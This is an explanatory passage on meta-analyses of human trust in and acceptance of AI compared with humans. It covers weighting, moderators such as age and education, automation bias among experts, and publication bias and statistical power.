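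### How a meta-analysis works

Researchers convert each study's result to a common scale, such as the standardised difference, and then average the results, giving more weight to precise studies. A common formula for the weight is:

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

SE is the study's standard error, and τ (tau) is how much the true effect typically varies between studies. Suppose a small study finds a difference of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.20, and a larger one finds 0.10 with a standard error of 0.10. If the true effect is the same in both, τ is 0, so the weights are 25 and 100 and the average is 0.16. If τ is 0.2, the weights are 12.5 and 20 and the average is 0.22. The small study counts for relatively more when τ is larger, because even a very large study estimates only one of many true effects.

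People's responses to AI vary widely across studies. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 comparisons of how people respond to an AI and to a human in the same role, from 136 studies with 119,358 participants. On average, people accepted the AI less than the human, by 0.15 standard deviations (interval 0.08 to 0.22). But in a quarter of the comparisons people favored the human by more than 0.42 standard deviations, and in another quarter they favored the AI by more than 0.26. Li and colleagues estimate that 93% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance.

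To explain such variation, researchers test moderators, which are features of a study or its participants that may change the result. They fit an equation like this one to the studies:

effect in a study = constant + b × (feature) + unexplained variation

If the feature is the participants' average age and b is −0.007, a study whose participants are 10 years older on average should show an effect 0.07 lower.

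This would be weak evidence that older people accept AI less. Studies with older participants may also ask about different tasks, such as medical care, which could explain the result. A sample's average age also doesn't show how widely ages vary. A sample split equally between 25- and 65-year-olds has the same average age as a sample of 45-year-olds.

### Which tasks people prefer AI for

In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues argue that people prefer AI to humans only when they see it as more capable and don't think the task needs personal treatment. Across 163 studies with 82,078 participants, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held (interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 (interval 0.37 to 0.63). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud but resist it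 in job interviews and therapy.

The gap of 0.77 is large, but it is between tasks, not people. MIT Sloan explains that coders rated how capable people would consider AI in each context, so two participants in the same study got the same capability rating even if one thought the AI was brilliant and the other thought it useless.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also tests whether people prefer AI for analytical tasks, as the Greek teacher who considered AI fair in science subjects might expect. It finds no evidence that they do. For tasks that coders rated as analytical and unemotional, people slightly preferred humans (−0.17, interval −0.35 to 0.02, where negative values favour humans). For emotional tasks that need less analysis, they had no clear preference (0.03, interval −0.34 to 0.40).

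Qin and colleagues tested only two participant traits as moderators: the share of women and whether participants were recruited through a crowdsourcing website. They did not test age, occupation or field of study. They included education only as the share of a country's adults with a college degree, and found that aversion to AI was stronger in more educated countries.

This does not show that graduates are more averse to AI. Suppose half the adults in one country have degrees, and preference for AI averages −0.5 among graduates and −0.7 among non-graduates, giving a national average of −0.6. In another country, a fifth have degrees, and the figures are −0.14 and −0.34, giving a national average of −0.3. The more educated country is more averse to AI, although graduates are less averse than non-graduates in both countries.

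Another meta-analysis, of 440 comparisons from studies of how consumers respond to AI and to humans, found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 and no detectable relationship between aversion and participants' average age. Whether the human was an expert mattered more. People preferred an expert to an AI by 0.27 but had no preference between an AI and a non-expert. Studies can therefore report different levels of aversion just because they compared AI with different kinds of people.

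### Background compared with tasks and systems

Meta-analyses of trust in machines predate modern chatbots. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) used 30 studies for its main comparisons. Yu's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (2025), pooled 120 studies of trust in AI and estimated how strongly trust correlates with personal traits and features of the system.

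The table puts some of Yu's results beside those of Li and colleagues. The rows marked "trust" come from Yu, with each correlation r converted to a standardised difference by the formula 2r/√(1 − r²). For a trait such as education, this compares people one standard deviation above the average with people one standard deviation below it. The rows marked "AI or human" come from Li and colleagues, and show how much each feature shifts acceptance of an AI relative to a human, after adjusting for the other features tested.

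| Factor | Kind | Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Background | Trust | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.08 |
| Sample 20 years older on average | Background | AI or human | −0.14 | −0.38 to 0.10 |
| Education | Background | Trust | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.26 |
| Mostly students | Background | AI or human | 0.02 | −0.18 to 0.22 |
| Experience with the task | Background | Trust | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
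| Experience with AI | Background | Trust | 0.41 | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Task involves moral judgment | Task | AI or human | −0.20 | −0.38 to −0.03 |
| Extra reward offered to participants | Task | AI or human | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.56 |
| AI acts instead of advising | System | AI or human | −0.34 | −0.46 to −0.21 |
| Better performance by the AI | System | Trust | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| AI seen as more capable than humans | System | AI or human | 0.48 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
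| More transparency about how the AI works | Presentation | Trust | 0.54 | 0.43 to 0.65 |

The estimates for age, education and being a student are close to zero, while most of those for tasks, systems and presentation are between 0.2 and 0.5. But some of the intervals for these background characteristics are wide. Li and colleagues found no significant effect of age, but their result doesn't rule out acceptance of AI being 0.38 lower in an older sample, a difference about as large as the effect of letting the AI act on its own.

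The comparison is also biased towards finding larger effects for systems than for people, because experimenters can choose how much their systems differ but can't make their participants more educated. For example, comparing an AI that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 55% of the time will probably show a larger effect than comparing AIs that are right 80% and 75% of the time.

Experience with AI has the largest effect size of any background trait in the table, but the estimate depends heavily on the type of study. Yu reports that experience and trust correlate at 0.47 in correlational studies, which are mostly surveys, and at 0.09 in experiments, a significant difference. People who like AI may both use it more and report more trust in it, which would produce a strong correlation in surveys even if experience had no effect on trust.

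The results on transparency are less certain than they appear in the table. Li and colleagues found that explaining how an AI works had no detectable effect on whether people accepted it, but only 7 of their 287 comparisons involved such an explanation. Their estimate for capability also depends on the method, rising from 0.26 to 0.48 after they adjusted for other features.

How advice is presented clearly affects how far people follow it. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers advice in general, the weight people gave to advice differed by roughly 0.4 standard deviations between advisers described as high and low quality, if individual weights vary as much as they did in Logg and colleagues' photograph task. The researchers also tested characteristics of the participants and the task, but information about the adviser's quality was the only unique predictor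 of the weight. Feedback can matter even more. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, when students had learned the right answers, their responses to a reliable and an unreliable chatbot differed by the equivalent of more than one standard deviation.

### Trust and behaviour in pooled studies

Yu's main estimates combine self-reported trust in AI with trusting behaviour, although the two are only weakly correlated (0.26, interval 0.04 to 0.48). In the Italian survey, the link between trust in automation and willingness to replace experts with AI was equally weak.

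Combining reported trust with trusting behaviour may hide an effect of age. Older people reported slightly less trust, with a correlation of −0.06 in 14 studies, but behaved slightly more trustingly, with a correlation of 0.13 in 6 studies. Yu's direct test found no significant difference between the types of measure. The 6 studies of behaviour had only 993 participants altogether, about a ninth as many as Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, in which older people were very slightly less likely to switch after AI advice. Yu's category of trusting behaviour also includes acts other than following a recommendation, such as sharing sensitive information.

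In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in trust*, Bailey and Leon avoid the problem with average ages by pooling studies that compare older and younger adults directly. Across 38 datasets, older adults were more trusting by 0.22 standard deviations. The gap was 0.33 when there were signs that trust was unwarranted, and 0.15 when there were signs that it was warranted. If this carried over to AI, older people might be more likely to accept advice that looks unreliable. But the meta-analysis is about trust in general, so it can't show whether they would.

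Yu also found that people who trusted AI more did worse at their tasks, with a correlation of −0.38. This correlation comes from only 4 studies in two articles, and in both articles trusting participants did worse because they followed the AI when it was wrong. The same trust could have improved their results if the AI had been more accurate.

### What the reviews leave out

Yu's coding scheme has a category for education related to technology, such as an engineering degree. This is the closest any of these meta-analyses comes to field of study, but Yu reports no pooled estimate for it, probably because the table of results includes only factors with at least three studies. The missing estimate doesn't show that people from different fields trust AI equally.

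Li and colleagues recorded whether participants were mostly students, but not their level of education, occupation or field of study. They found almost no difference (0.03) between professional and consumer uses of AI. These categories describe where people would use the AI, not whether the participants were professionals, so a student who imagines an algorithm advising a judge counts as professional use.

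Some reviews discuss professionals without pooling effect sizes. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias gave experts tasks that matched their work, and three further studies of this kind found much weaker evidence of the bias.

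The survey suggests that much of the automation bias in earlier studies could come from participants who had no reason to check the AI's advice. If so, comparing online workers with doctors at work would exaggerate the effect of being a doctor. But the survey counts studies, a crude method that ignores how large each effect was and how many people took part. Because experts are hard to recruit, experiments on them may be too small to detect an effect. The survey's categories of studies with automation bias also add up to ten instead of nine.

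*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports patient-safety concerns in 31 of 140 studies. Only three studies suggested that vulnerability differs by role and experience. They suggested that non-specialists and resident doctors benefit from AI but are also more likely to accept its output uncritically.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of AI risks, concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The report does not list profession, education or age as influences. This omission fits the pooled results, but may also reflect how rarely researchers have tested these traits well.

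### Publication bias and small samples

Publication bias occurs when researchers or journals are more likely to publish striking results than unremarkable ones, which makes the average published effect too large. A common check is to plot each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so the plot is lopsided if those with weak or opposite results are missing.

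Yu reports little sign of publication bias, as do Li and colleagues. Yu calculates that 1,374,366 unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to make the overall result non-significant. But this calculation pools every factor, from age to the AI's performance, so it does not show that any particular estimate is reliable.

Such checks can also miss selective reporting within a published paper. A team may publish an experiment because it found a large label effect, and mention age only if age made a difference. Researchers usually record participants' ages, yet only 22 of Yu's 120 studies provided an estimate for age, and 8 provided one for education. Yu also left out 67 articles that did not report the necessary statistics.

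Small samples make selective reporting more harmful. Suppose the label effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger among engineers than among historians. An experiment with 200 people from each field, with half of each group shown each label, would estimate this difference with a standard error of 0.2. The estimate would have to be at least about 0.39 to be significant, and that would happen only about 17% of the time. If researchers published only significant results, readers would see a difference at least twice as large as the real one. The differences between subgroups of Greek teachers could be exaggerated in the same way.

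Small samples also produce uninformative null results. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, less expert participants moved further towards the AI's advice, but more expert participants rated the AI 0.41 standard deviations higher for moral trust. The researchers found no reliable sign that the AI's style or its use of context affected the two groups differently. But each condition had only 36 to 52 of the more expert participants. Even if the effect among novices were known exactly, the effect among experts would have to differ from it by at least about 0.6 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

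Pooling could solve this problem if researchers reported every comparison, whether or not it was significant. Eight experiments like the one with engineers and historians would together have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.2. Pooling participants' individual answers would be even better, because researchers could then compare engineers with historians who had seen the same advice in the same study, instead of relying on averages for whole samples.
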